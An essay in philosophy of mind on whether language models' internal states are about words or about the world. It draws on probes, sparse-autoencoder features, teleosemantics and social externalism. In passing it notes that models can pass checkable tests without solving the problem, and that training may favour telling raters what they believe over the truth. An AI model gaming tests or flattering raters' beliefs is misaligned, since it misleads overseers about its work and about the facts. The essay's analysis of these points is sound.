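Suppose a language model has been given only text and has an internal state that becomes active when the text is about dogs. Dogs have affected the model only through people's writing.

On Dretske's definition, the state seems to carry information about the text. Given the state, the word "dog" or something like it has almost certainly appeared, but it is much less certain that there was ever a dog, since people also write about imaginary dogs.

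Fodor's test appears to give the same answer. Suppose English speakers decided tomorrow to call dogs "wuffs". A model whose training had finished yesterday would still enter the state in response to the word "dog", even though dogs no longer led people to use that word. But if the model stopped reacting to the word, dogs could not affect the state. The state's connection to dogs therefore depends on its connection to the word, and not the other way round, so on this test the state is about the word "dog".

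A defender of the model might also appeal to history, since the state wouldn't exist if there had never been any dogs for people to write about. This is true, but the state wouldn't exist without keyboards either, and nobody thinks it is about keyboards.

I think a better defence is that the word "dog" is only one of many things that could activate the state, which might also respond to "chien", to "Fido", or to "the animal that bit the postman". If we stopped the model from reacting to the letters *d-o-g*, these other expressions would still activate it. They have little in common apart from being ways of writing about dogs. A sceptic can still say that the state is about a very long disjunction of expressions. But a sceptic could also say that my own thoughts of dogs are about a very long disjunction of patterns on my retina, and most of us would reject that.

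Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, rely on a related comparison between language models and human perception. Dogs cause people to write about dogs, and the writing causes states in the model, so a causal chain connects dogs to the model. Human perception also depends on a causal chain. In Dretske's doorbell example, the sound reaching your ear carries the information that the bell is ringing, and the bell's ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button. By the xerox principle, the sound therefore also carries the information that someone is pressing the button.

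This shows that a state can be about something further away despite an intermediate cause. But the xerox principle applies only when every link in the chain carries the information, and writing is an unreliable link. Light with the pattern of a dog seldom reaches your eye unless there is a dog, or at least a good picture of one, whereas people also write about dogs when they are making up stories, lying or mistaken. Even ten links that were each 99 per cent reliable would make a chain only about 90 per cent reliable.

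When you see a dog, you can also walk round it, call it or stroke it. The patterns on your retina keep changing while you go on thinking about the same dog, which is a reason to say that your thought keeps track of the dog and not of any one pattern. A model that only reads may compare many descriptions of dogs in general, but it can't look again at a particular dog or interact with it.

Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that a sensible causal theory has to allow more than one kind of causal connection. They borrow Stampe's example of a barometer, which represents an approaching storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading. A fall in air pressure causes both. This makes it easier for a model's states to be about dogs. It also makes the disjunction problem harder, since the more kinds of connection we allow, the more things each state is connected to. (A word may also keep its reference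 through a chain of speakers who intend to use it as others do, but that is a different idea from reliable causation.)

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument against text-only systems in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands talk by telegraph while a highly intelligent octopus listens in on the cable. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it notices patterns in the messages and in time can imitate one of the speakers well, even on subjects such as trees. Then one islander invents a catapult and tells the other about it. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus has no idea what a catapult is. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't connect its words to the world.

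The argument combines a claim about meaning with a prediction that such a system would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. One can check the prediction by describing an unfamiliar object to a model and asking about it.

Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick did something like this with GPT-4 in 2023, in an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe. In one story, Jane wants to wipe up some water and ties a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick. Later John finds the object and presses the cloth against a spill. Musker and Pavlick changed details of such stories and asked whether the object counted as a mop. GPT-4's judgements were very like people's, and depended more on what the object was made of and how somebody used it than on why somebody had made it. This counts against the prediction, but not decisively, because GPT-4 had read about mops, whereas the octopus had never heard of a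 catapult.

The claim about meaning is harder to test. Goldstein and Levinstein don't have a firm view about the octopus, but they point out that it could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite an experiment by Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. Although the networks received only the sequences, the researchers found that their internal activity encoded how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. So learning to predict can lead a network to track a hidden cause. But another process with the same pattern of hidden states would have produced the same activity, so the experiment doesn't show how an octopus could think about catapults in particular.

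### Cameras and tools

Many current systems take images as well as text, so they are no longer in the octopus's position. Suppose photographs of dogs and the word "dog" activate the same internal state. If the model stopped reacting to the word, the photographs would still activate the state, so Fodor's test no longer favours the word. The causal chain from a dog through a camera to the model is also much more like the chain through a human eye than the chain through text is, and it doesn't depend on anyone choosing to write something true.

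Tools also let a model affect things in the world. A model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message can change a file and find out what happened. Its contact with the file is at least as direct as a human programmer's. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention PaLM-E, a system that connects a language model to a robotic arm and can pick out a bag of crisps on request. They therefore call the objection from missing senses fragile, because even if it succeeds against a text-only model, it fails against a similar model with a camera.

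I think they are right about this, but a camera doesn't solve the disjunction problem. If a horse in poor light activates the state, we still have to explain why the state misrepresents the horse as a dog rather than correctly representing it as "dog or horse in poor light". We had the same problem with frogs, even though they have good eyes.

### Probes and interventions

Philosophers' conditions on content are useful to researchers only if somebody can test them. Jacqueline Harding has argued that probes provide a test of whether a state carries information. Verb agreement shows how this works. Researchers give a model many sentences, record its internal activity as a list of numbers **x**, and label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural. A linear probe then learns a list of weights **w** and a number *b*, and calculates

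**w** · **x** + *b*

A positive score might mean "plural" and a negative score "singular". If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activity carries information about grammatical number, though usually with a probability slightly below the 1 that Dretske requires.

The researchers have to choose their examples carefully. If every plural subject ended in *s*, the probe might learn to detect a final *s*, so the examples should include words like "children". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make the same point about politicians. A probe trained on texts that mention politicians may learn to detect people or politics instead. Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible accidental correlations grows with the size of the model, so a search through a large network is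 more likely to find something that fits by chance.

Even a perfect probe shows very little by itself. Anyone who knows English can tell from the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are missing" that its subject is plural, so a plain copy of the sentence carries that information. A powerful enough probe could extract it from activity that only recorded the words. We therefore also need to know whether the model uses the information.

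Interventions test this. Lasri and colleagues erased the information about number, but researchers can also switch it between singular and plural. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a model that has read "I ate these" and predicts "apples". If we edit its internal activity from plural to singular and it then predicts "apple", the model was using the state we edited. The edited state is singular although the text is plural, and the model continues as if the text were singular. This is about as close as an experiment has come to showing a state that is wrong, rather than one that just has an unusual cause.

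Here the state is about the word, not the number of things, since "scissors" takes a plural verb even when there is only one pair. But as with "red", an intervention that makes a model write about dogs doesn't show whether the state is about the animals or the word.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic. They list five conditions from the main theories of representation: that internal states carry information, cause behaviour, support recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five, using a small network that plays Othello as a running example. They admit that some of these conditions come in degrees and that even a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, may partly meet some of them, but they think language models do much better. Their case that models have internal states worth calling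 representations is strong, but it gives weaker support to the claim that any given state is about dogs, because a state could meet every condition and still leave several candidates for what it is about.

### Features as concepts

Beckmann and Queloz go further and argue that models have something like conceptual understanding. They hold that understanding consists in grasping connections. On their account, a concept connects the many ways one thing can appear, and they think features do the same inside a model.

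A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity. Features are hard to find because a network stores more of them than it has units, so each unit takes part in many. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. They then look at which inputs make each number large.

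Using this method on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active for different descriptions of the bridge in different languages, and for pictures of it. They also checked whether it was simply a feature for bridges or landmarks, and found that other bridges activated it only weakly. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by identifying itself as the Golden Gate Bridge rather than as an AI without a physical form.

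The researchers found millions of other features in the same model, including one for transport infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. Tarng and colleagues (2025) later found a feature for eyes that responded to the word in several languages and to the colon in ":)". Goldstein and Levinstein report that in Claude 3.5 Haiku the same core features become active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and that separate machinery for each language handles only the last step of putting the answer into words.

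These findings are good evidence against the idea that the model's states are about particular words. It would be odd to say that a state is about the English word "eye" when a drawing made of punctuation also activates it. But the findings don't remove the disjunction problem. When a colon activates the eye feature, the model may have recognised a picture of an eye, or the feature may be about both eyes and certain uses of colons. I would say the first, but mainly because I would describe a person who saw the face in ":)" that way.

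Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that sparse autoencoders can split one feature into several, merge features that should be separate, or pick up statistical accidents. The bridge experiment is some evidence against an accident, which would be unlikely to make a chatbot talk about one particular bridge. But the experiment set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, far outside the model's ordinary operation. It shows that the feature can control what the model says, though gentler interventions are better evidence of what the feature normally does.

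### The parrot inside the network

The main objection to counting features as concepts is that a feature is itself a responsive disposition. Beckmann and Queloz say that a feature exists because training has disposed part of the network to become active for certain inputs. If a parrot's disposition to squawk at red things isn't a concept, it is unclear why such a disposition would become one inside a network that has several million of them. Responding to a variety of inputs doesn't seem to make it a concept either. A parrot could learn to give the same squawk for the bridge, its name in French and a postcard of it, and Brandom would say that the parrot had learned a more complicated label.

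Beckmann and Queloz consider a similar objection, that a feature might be correlated with the bridge without being about it. One of their answers is that features have a causal role, as the bridge experiment shows. This answers the charge that the feature has no effect, but the photocell wired to a loudspeaker has an effect too. If an engineer turned up the current, the loudspeaker would play "That's red" for everything in the room.

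Another answer is that features can be applied correctly or incorrectly. Beckmann and Queloz note that some philosophers think it is enough that other people can assess the result, but the parrot's trainer can also assess its squawks. Others appeal to the function that a feature acquires in training. That function may well give the feature a content, but the parrot's response also came from training.

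Their best answer is that features are connected. When the feature for cats is active, later parts of the network can activate features for mammals and fur. Nothing like this happens in the photocell, and we have no reason to think it happens in Brandom's parrot. These connections also make the objection less damaging. Each cell in a human brain has only responsive dispositions, yet we don't conclude that people lack concepts. Likewise, we can't conclude that a model lacks concepts just because it consists of such dispositions, since what matters is how they are organised.

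But this answer gives up the idea that reliable causes are enough. The cat feature's effects, rather than its causes, now distinguish it from the parrot's response. We also need to know whether these links amount to understanding what follows from being a cat. Beckmann and Queloz describe two routes by which Claude 3.5 completes the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The name activates a feature for basketball, while the words "plays" and "sport" raise the activity of features for sports in general, including football. The first route depends on something the model has learned about Jordan, but the second would help produce the name of a sport whoever the sentence was about.

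## Meaning from function and selection

A heart reliably pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive and the noise did nothing for them. A heart that thumps without pumping is malfunctioning. Teleosemantics explains the content of internal states in a similar way. It holds that a state is about whatever evolution or learning selected it to track, and that the state is wrong when something else sets it off.

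This gives us a reason to say that the frog was mistaken about the bees. Frogs have the state because it led their ancestors to eat flies. Bees set it off too, but being stung didn't help frogs reproduce. So the state's function seems to be tracking flies alone, rather than flies or bees.

A signal need not mean whatever most often causes it. Suppose rabbits of some species thump the ground at any sudden shadow, and a hawk casts only one such shadow in fifty. The habit survived because it sometimes led rabbits to run from a hawk, so a thump means that there is a hawk, even though it is wrong 98 per cent of the time. On a theory based on frequencies, the thump would have to mean a cloud or a branch.

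*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post about research on how AI systems work internally, describes the larger project as trying to determine what a collection of atoms represents from the natural facts. Selection suits this project well because it doesn't require an interpreter. Frogs, for example, evolved without anyone to interpret them.

### What the frog's state is about

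A fly is an insect, a piece of food, and a small, dark, moving thing. Eating flies helped the frog's ancestors, but this isn't yet enough to determine which of these the state is about.

Ruth Millikan, who set out her version of teleosemantics in 1984, looks at how the rest of the animal uses the state. When the state occurs, the frog shoots out its tongue and swallows. This helped the frog's ancestors only when what they swallowed was nourishing, so on her account the state means, roughly, that there is food here. If a biologist triggers the state by flicking a black pellet past the frog, the state is false.

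Karen Neander, who defended her version in a 2017 book, argues that what the state means depends on what it evolved to respond to. The frog's eye can't detect nourishment, but evolution favoured frogs whose eyes and brains responded to small, dark, moving things, because in a pond most of these are food. On Neander's account, the state means that there is a small, dark, moving thing, so it is correct about the pellet. It is also correct about the bee, so accepting her account means giving up the verdict we started with. The state would be false if a damaged nerve cell set it off when nothing was there.

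How biologists explain vision supports Neander. To explain how a frog finds its prey, they describe the sizes and movements that its nerve cells respond to, and they mention nutrition only to explain why the frog hunts. But Millikan can reply that we often think about things without being able to tell them from imitations, as when a prospector looks for gold but can't tell it from fool's gold.

Neander also has to explain why the state isn't about the pattern of light on the frog's retina. She answers that the frog responds to the pattern as a means of responding to the thing in front of it, not the other way round. If this is right, a state in a language model could respond to words as a means of responding to dogs, provided training favoured it for doing so.

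Evolution can't have given us a state with the function of tracking traffic lights. As Landau and Keren explain, Nicholas Shea therefore holds that a state can also acquire a function through learning or design, if it plays a reliable role in the system's success. Herrnstein's pigeons got food for pecking at photographs of people. Whatever state prompted the pecking persisted because it led to food, so on Shea's account it could have a function that the pigeons' ancestors never needed. States in artificial networks, which learn but did not evolve, could also acquire functions this way.

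### An accidental duplicate

In 1987 Donald Davidson described a case that has been a problem for teleosemantics ever since. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks like the original and says "That's red" when he sees a tomato. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so neither evolution nor learning has given his states a function. On a strict version of the theory, he isn't thinking about the tomato or anything else.

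Many people find this hard to believe, since Swampman's brain works in the same way as the man's. A defender can reply that history sometimes makes this kind of difference. A hollow that rain has worn in a rock isn't a footprint, even if it fits somebody's foot exactly. Shea's version softens the result. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but thinks Swampman would acquire them as he dealt with his surroundings and learned from his successes and failures.

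In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe a machine version called Swamp LLM. One language model is trained as usual. Another starts with random weights that, by extraordinary luck, exactly match the trained model's final weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the untrained model's states would be about nothing, because without a history there is no basis for counting some of its outputs as successes and others as failures. Even a little further training would begin to provide that basis.

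Unlike the lucky model, a copy of a trained model on a second computer has its weights because of the training, much as a frog has its eyes because of what eyes did for its ancestors. The lucky model is a problem for anyone who wants to find out what a network represents by looking inside it, because every probe and intervention would give the same result on the lucky model as on the trained one. If history fixes content, researchers also need to know how a model came to have its weights.

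### What predicting text selects for

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that a model trained only to predict text can represent words but not the things they stand for. He infers what a system's parts represent from what the whole system is supposed to do. A medical chatbot is supposed to diagnose patients. To do this well, it needs to track facts such as a red patch on a patient's calf, so some of its states probably represent skin and rashes. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, only had to produce likely continuations of a text. This required tracking which words it had received, their order, and which words tend to follow them.

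GPT-3 also answered 64.3 per cent of the questions on a test of general knowledge correctly, but Butlin is not persuaded that this shows it represented more than words. If the model can output that Richard I was king of England before John, it may represent only that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. One would also expect such a model to repeat popular mistakes. Somebody could use GPT-3 to diagnose a rash, but a use that began after training did not shape the weights, so it doesn't give them a new function.

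Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree. They start from Stevan Harnad's 1990 puzzle, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never connects the characters to the things they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same problem for the vectors inside a language model. People have used the word "grounding" for several supposed solutions, such as linking words to mental images, to other words or to a database. These don't solve the problem because they link one representation to another. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model needs referential grounding, a connection between a representation and the thing itself.

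They think such a connection requires that a state carry information about the thing, even if only through what people write, and that a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information. They claim only that a model's states can be about things, not that the model understands them. Cells in our visual cortex, for example, represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

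Part of their case concerns pre-training. The training algorithm tries to reduce a quantity known as the loss:

L = −Σ log₂ P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The correct next token adds about 0.15 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 3.3 if the network gave it a probability of only 0.1. An ideal code based on the network's predictions would need that same number of bits to store the token, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. Delétang and colleagues (2024), whom Coelho Mollo and Millière cite, showed that prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent.

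A good way to compress a text is to keep track of what it describes. There are thousands of ways to report that the home team is winning 2–1, and a network would use its weights much more efficiently with a state that tracks the score than by memorising which words follow each report. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training will tend to favour such states, and that this gives the states the function of tracking something outside the text. They make this claim tentatively and only for limited domains. Their best example is the Othello network, which developed states that tracked the board.

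Training rewarded only prediction, but tracking what is true might be a way of predicting text. Similarly, natural selection rewarded frogs only for having descendants, and the frog has a state about flies because tracking flies was a way of having them. Butlin might seem to be arguing that prediction is all the model does, since training rewarded nothing else. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) quotes a sceptic who puts this conclusion more bluntly, saying that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". By the same reasoning, everything in a frog would be about having descendants. The paper treats the idea that models track truth in order to predict text as a live hypothesis, but leaves open the possibility that they have nothing like beliefs.

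Butlin's argument is more careful than the sceptic's, since he asks what information a predictor would need. But he seems too confident that a predictor could use only statistics about words, because the Othello network made better predictions by keeping track of the board.

Another reason to doubt that pre-training selects for states about the world is that text can be wrong. The frog's ancestor went hungry if there was no fly, but if a newspaper reported the wrong score, the network would reduce its loss by predicting that score. It would do just as well with a match in a novel. So training seems to favour a state that tracks the score according to the text, whether or not the match happened that way. Such a state is still more than a record of which words go together, but it isn't about the actual match. Othello may be such a good example for Coelho Mollo and Millière partly because a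 list of legal moves determines the position on the board and so can't misreport it.

### Word vectors

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* gives a detailed teleosemantic account of one algorithm that produces embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words, like the single vector that "bank" has before a language model takes the rest of the sentence into account. Mallory follows Millikan in looking at how the rest of a system uses a representation. He also borrows her notion of a pushmi-pullyu representation, which both describes something and directs somebody to act. For example, a hen's food call tells her chicks that there is food and tells them to come.

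Mallory argues that embeddings are representations of this kind and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. The embedding for "rash" would then describe the words that tend to appear around it, not a skin condition. He also argues that the embeddings form a system in which a change from one vector to another corresponds to a change in what they represent, much as moving a pin across a map changes which place it marks.

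This supports Butlin's view for embeddings. It doesn't settle what the later layers of a language model represent, after the network has combined the words of a whole passage. It is even less informative about what happens once developers reward the model for something other than prediction.

### Rewarding true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns post-training. If the people who rank a model's answers prefer accurate ones, the model does better by saying that the capital of Australia is Canberra than by saying Sydney. The states that help it answer correctly then survive because they carry information about Australia, and so they acquire the function of carrying it. The model can still make things up, because states can be about something and sometimes fail to do what training selected them for.

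They think other aims of post-training may have similar effects. For example, a helpful answer to a question about mending a tap depends on how taps work. But accuracy is the clearest case, and they limit the argument to subjects on which the training rewarded accuracy.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that post-training should make the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing, because pre-training makes models so impressive and post-training only adjusts them for particular tasks. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness is irrelevant, since very simple animals have states with content. This seems right, and post-training could give a new function to a state that pre-training had built, just as feathers may first have spread because they kept animals warm and later acquired a function in flight. But one would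 need to show that it did so for the state in question. If the raters only asked about capitals and taps, it is not obvious that a state for skin acquired any new function.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, raises a more serious difficulty. It argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. Suppose raters judge a thousand answers and are mistaken about twenty of the questions. They would approve 980 answers from a model that always gave the true answer and all thousand from a model that always gave the answer they believed, so selection favours the second model.

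*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) illustrates how common this situation is with an imaginary credit-scoring system called SmartCredit. Its programmers repeatedly adjusted the network to bring its scores closer to those that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. When it gives Lucie a score of 550 and the bank turns down her mortgage, the bank says that the number represents how creditworthy she is. But if the assessors were biased against people like Lucie, the training rewarded the network for reproducing that bias. One could just as well say that 550 represents how creditworthy an assessor would have judged her to be, in which case the number is correct and the bank has misunderstood it.

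*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) raises the more general worry that nothing guarantees a model stays connected to the world, because people can alter the training text and the ratings as they please. Requiring such a guarantee is too strict, since an experimenter could also fill a pond with pellets. A theory of content has to explain how the connection came about, but it doesn't have to guarantee that nobody could break it.

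Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that children also learn from other people's approval. A father who says "Yes, that's a dog" rewards his daughter for agreeing with him, and he would have praised her for calling a wolf a dog if he had made the same mistake. Most of us still think that she learns about dogs and not about her father's beliefs. But she also meets dogs when he isn't there, and their behavior, such as biting, can correct what she learned from him. A model that learns only from ratings has no such check. It would help if the raters looked things up before they answered, because this would reduce, though not eliminate, the cases in which the answer that pleases them isn't the true one.

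The ICML paper goes on to argue that, at least where understanding is concerned, a system can be competent about the world without having states directed at it, so the paper doesn't conclude that models are stupid. If this argument is right, the dispute about what training selects for would matter more to what a model's states are about than to whether the model understands skin.

### Whether adjusting weights is selection

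All these arguments assume that training selects for something. In natural selection, animals differ from each other and some leave more offspring than others. A network has no offspring. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight *w* were slightly larger, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

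w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as *w* increases, and η sets the size of the step. Cappelen and Dever describe SmartCredit's training as making small changes to the weights and checking whether they improve the score. The mathematics makes it unnecessary to build and test slightly different networks, although this description suggests a contest between them.

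*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that gradient descent is enough like evolution to satisfy the theory. Someone who thinks functions require a population of rivals would disagree, but would also have trouble attributing functions to what Herrnstein's pigeons learned, since each pigeon learned through changes in its own brain. On Shea's account, what matters is that feedback preserves a state because of what the state does, and gradient descent seems to meet this condition.

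However, it doesn't follow that every state in a trained network has a function. Gradient descent changes billions of weights at once, and some of the resulting states may be by-products, like the thumping of the heart. Others may be left over from the random weights the network started with. To show that a state has a function, researchers would need evidence that it helped reduce the loss and that this is why the network still has it. Erasing the state from the finished network would show only what it does now. Researchers could get better evidence by saving copies of the network during training and checking whether the state grew stronger after it began to improve the predictions.

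### Cameras, robots and tests

A camera gives a model a better causal connection to dogs, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that it doesn't give the model's states a function. CLIP, for example, learned to predict which pictures and captions belonged together, and its training rewarded correct matches whatever the world was like. They conclude that images are not enough for referential grounding. Images aren't necessary either, since they think post-training can supply grounding for a model trained only on text.

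They make the same argument about bodies. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps, which a robot carries out. But nobody adjusts the language model when the robot drops a cup, so attaching a robot doesn't change what the model's states are about. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of their paper, keeps the claim that a language model needs neither images nor a body.

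Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe an imaginary implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. Engineers could train a network on millions of these recordings to predict what comes next. The network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking, which no text-only model could do. But it would still be predicting records of other people's interactions with the world, just as a language model predicts their writing. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but consider this a difference of degree.

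Training that depends on what the robot achieves is different. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and the company Physical Intelligence's models, which learn from images, instructions, the positions of a robot's joints and records of its movements. They say that at least some of these models' states persist because they help the robot choose actions that change the world in the intended way. Such a state is much like the frog's. If it indicates a cup where there is none, the gripper closes on nothing, whatever anybody believes about the cup.

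By 2025 developers were also rewarding language models for solving problems whose solutions a computer could check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. This weakens the objection from human beliefs, since a program can fail a test that everyone expected it to pass. But people write the tests, and a model can sometimes find a way to pass them without solving the problem. Its states would then have the function of tracking what the tests check, as Neander's frog tracks small, dark, moving things.

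Rewards like these strengthen the case for meaning only in states that affect the outcome. A robot that learns to stack cups may acquire states about cups, and a model that learns to fix programs may acquire states about programs. Neither result is evidence that a model represents skin, unless its training also depended on what happened to somebody's skin.

### Using a system's purpose instead of its history

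*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes leaving the history of training out of the theory of content, also called metasemantics. Etiological functions are those that come from a thing's history. The paper points out that AI systems are artefacts, so their functions may come from the people who make and use them. If people design, deploy or use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then that is its deployment function, even if it learned only to predict text.

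The functions of the chatbot's parts are harder to identify, because nobody designed the parts and engineers may have no idea what they do. The paper compares them to minerals in Roman concrete. The Romans wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and theirs did because certain minerals in it formed tiny plates that resisted cracking. The paper argues that forming these plates was the minerals' function, even though no Roman knew about it, because that was how they helped the concrete last as the Romans wanted. In the same way, a state inside a chatbot has the function of carrying information about Australia if that is how it helps the chatbot answer questions. The state misrepresents Australia when it fails to carry that information.

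This account gives Swamp LLM contents as soon as a company starts using it. It also fits the interests of engineers, who usually want to know why a model fails at the task they are using it for, not what helped it during training. Butlin would object that such a use has had no effect on the weights, but this may matter little to someone who wants to know why a chatbot told a patient that her rash was harmless.

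The drawback is that the same state can be about different things depending on what people use the model for. Suppose one company uses a model to answer questions about medicine, and another uses an identical copy to write dialogue for quack doctors in a novel. A state that makes the model recommend a useless ointment would be misrepresenting the ointment in the first case and working as intended in the second. We accept this for gauges, whose readings are about petrol only because of how somebody installed them, but it is harder to accept for thoughts. And if people's purposes supply the content, the model seems to depend on people for its meaning, which is the problem Harnad raised with his puzzle.

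### Whether words are what needs grounding

In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2023) describes grounding as an encounter between an organism and its surroundings in which something matters to the organism. A cat that hunts a mouse is already in touch with the mouse without words and, in his view, without representations that could be true or false. A child likewise knows cats by sight and touch before she learns what to call them. On his account, language only has to fit in with these encounters. He therefore thinks philosophers in this discussion are wrong to start by asking how the word "cat" gets connected to cats, as though the word were missing something.

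He accordingly thinks teleosemantics works better for frogs than for language models. A frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry, but a model faces no such danger, and its training selects it for producing suitable language. Any connection it has to the world comes from the people who rate its answers. He concludes that no verbal test could distinguish a system with real grounding from one that was simply very good with language.

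He argues in part that language can only produce descriptions of grounding, never grounding itself. This is true, but a description of grounding could still help us find out which systems have it, just as biologists can use a description of digestion to find out which animals digest grass. His point about hunger and danger is better, because it makes no difference to a model whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, except through what people say about its answers. But he would need a further argument to show that a state can't be about something unless that thing matters to the system. A robot trained on whether it grips a cup doesn't get hungry, but its success still depends on the cup being there.

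Harnad takes a position in between. In *Vector Grounding?*, a published exchange from June 2023, an anonymous correspondent suggests to him that language models are grounded indirectly, as blind people know about the visible world from what sighted people tell them. Harnad answers that people can learn from others' words only if they already have some words connected directly to things. A blind man knows what an apple is from holding and eating apples, and can then learn from others that some are red. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that holding an apple only gives the man more representations, so we still need to explain what makes those about apples. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that a system could do without such representations.

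### Looking for mistakes inside a network

If a state can be about something only if it can be wrong, researchers should look for states that are wrong. They can produce one by intervening on a model, for example by switching its state from plural to singular just after it has read "I ate these". Jacqueline Harding has proposed that a network's activity counts as a representation only if it carries information, is useful to the network, and can misrepresent in this way.

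Such experiments need controls. *Representation in large language models* warns that the state may have been doing something even if nothing changes after the intervention, because networks often hold the same information in several places. The intervention may also alter more than intended. Researchers can check for this by training a probe for something else, such as the tense of the verb, and testing whether it still works after they have changed the number. The paper concludes that these difficulties are practical and can be solved in principle.

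A mistake that nobody had deliberately introduced would be more convincing. Suppose a model reads a long story in which Anna leaves the kitchen, but a probe indicates that the model's internal state still places her there. When asked where she is, the model outputs that she is by the stove. If correcting the state also corrected the answer, we would have a good explanation of the error, and that explanation would require us to describe the state as wrong.

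But the test alone can't establish what a state is about. Suppose a state becomes active for true sentences, and also for the false sentence that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. This is a mistake if the state's function is to track the truth, but not if its function is to track what most people believe. In either case, changing the state might make the model classify the sentence as false. To decide which function the state has, we would have to know what the training rewarded or, if the supporters of deployment functions are right, what people are using the model for.

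Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their 2026 post that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien, because the pressures that shaped them were so unlike the ones that shaped us. Training might favour a state that covers dogs, the wolves in fairy tales and anything else that raters accept as a dog, a category we have no word for. Such a state could represent something, and could misrepresent it, without being a concept of dogs.

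## Meaning borrowed from other speakers

In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. As far as he knew, both were just large trees that lose their leaves in autumn. Yet when he said there were elms in the park, he was talking about elms, and he would have been wrong if the trees were beeches. What he knew about elms couldn't explain this, because it was equally true of beeches. Putnam's explanation was that some speakers can tell the two trees apart, and the rest of us use "elm" for whatever those speakers would count as an elm.

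Putnam's word "elm" excludes beeches because its reference depends on which trees other people call elms. A theory that considered only his own responses would have trouble explaining this. A beech would make him think of elms as readily as an elm would, so the theory would imply that his thought is about elms or beeches, just as the frog's state seemed to be about flies or bees.

Tyler Burge extended the idea from words to thoughts in 1979. He describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. The patient tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor says it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. He seems to have had a false belief about arthritis. Burge then imagines a man with the same body and the same history in a community where people also use "arthritis"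 for certain ailments of the thigh. That man would have been thinking about a wider class of ailments, and he might have been right. Since nothing inside the two men differs, what they are thinking must depend partly on how the people around them use the word. Philosophers call this view social externalism.

On this view, a person can be very ignorant about something and still have the concept of it. In a later paper Burge imagines someone who believes sofas are religious artefacts, and social externalists usually allow that even he has the concept of a sofa. Others think a person whose beliefs are odd enough no longer shares our concept. But if the externalists are right, a state that covers both dogs and the wolves in fairy tales could still belong to a concept of dogs, provided the thinker's word "dog" gets its meaning from how the rest of us use it.

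### How a chatbot might share our concepts

In 2021, Butlin used social externalism to argue that a chatbot could have many of our concepts without ever perceiving anything. He had in mind a medical chatbot that diagnosed patients, not a model trained only to predict text. The distinction is less clear now that most chatbots are language models with post-training.

Butlin considers three explanations of how a person's concept can get its content from a public word, and argues that each would also work for a chatbot. One is deference, a willingness to correct one's own use of a word to match other speakers' use. Suppose a patient has a rash where someone drew on his skin with a marker pen, and the chatbot calls the drawing a tattoo. The patient explains that it isn't one, and the chatbot stops using the word for such drawings. Butlin expects a good chatbot to behave this way, because insisting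 on its own meanings would make it bad at its job.

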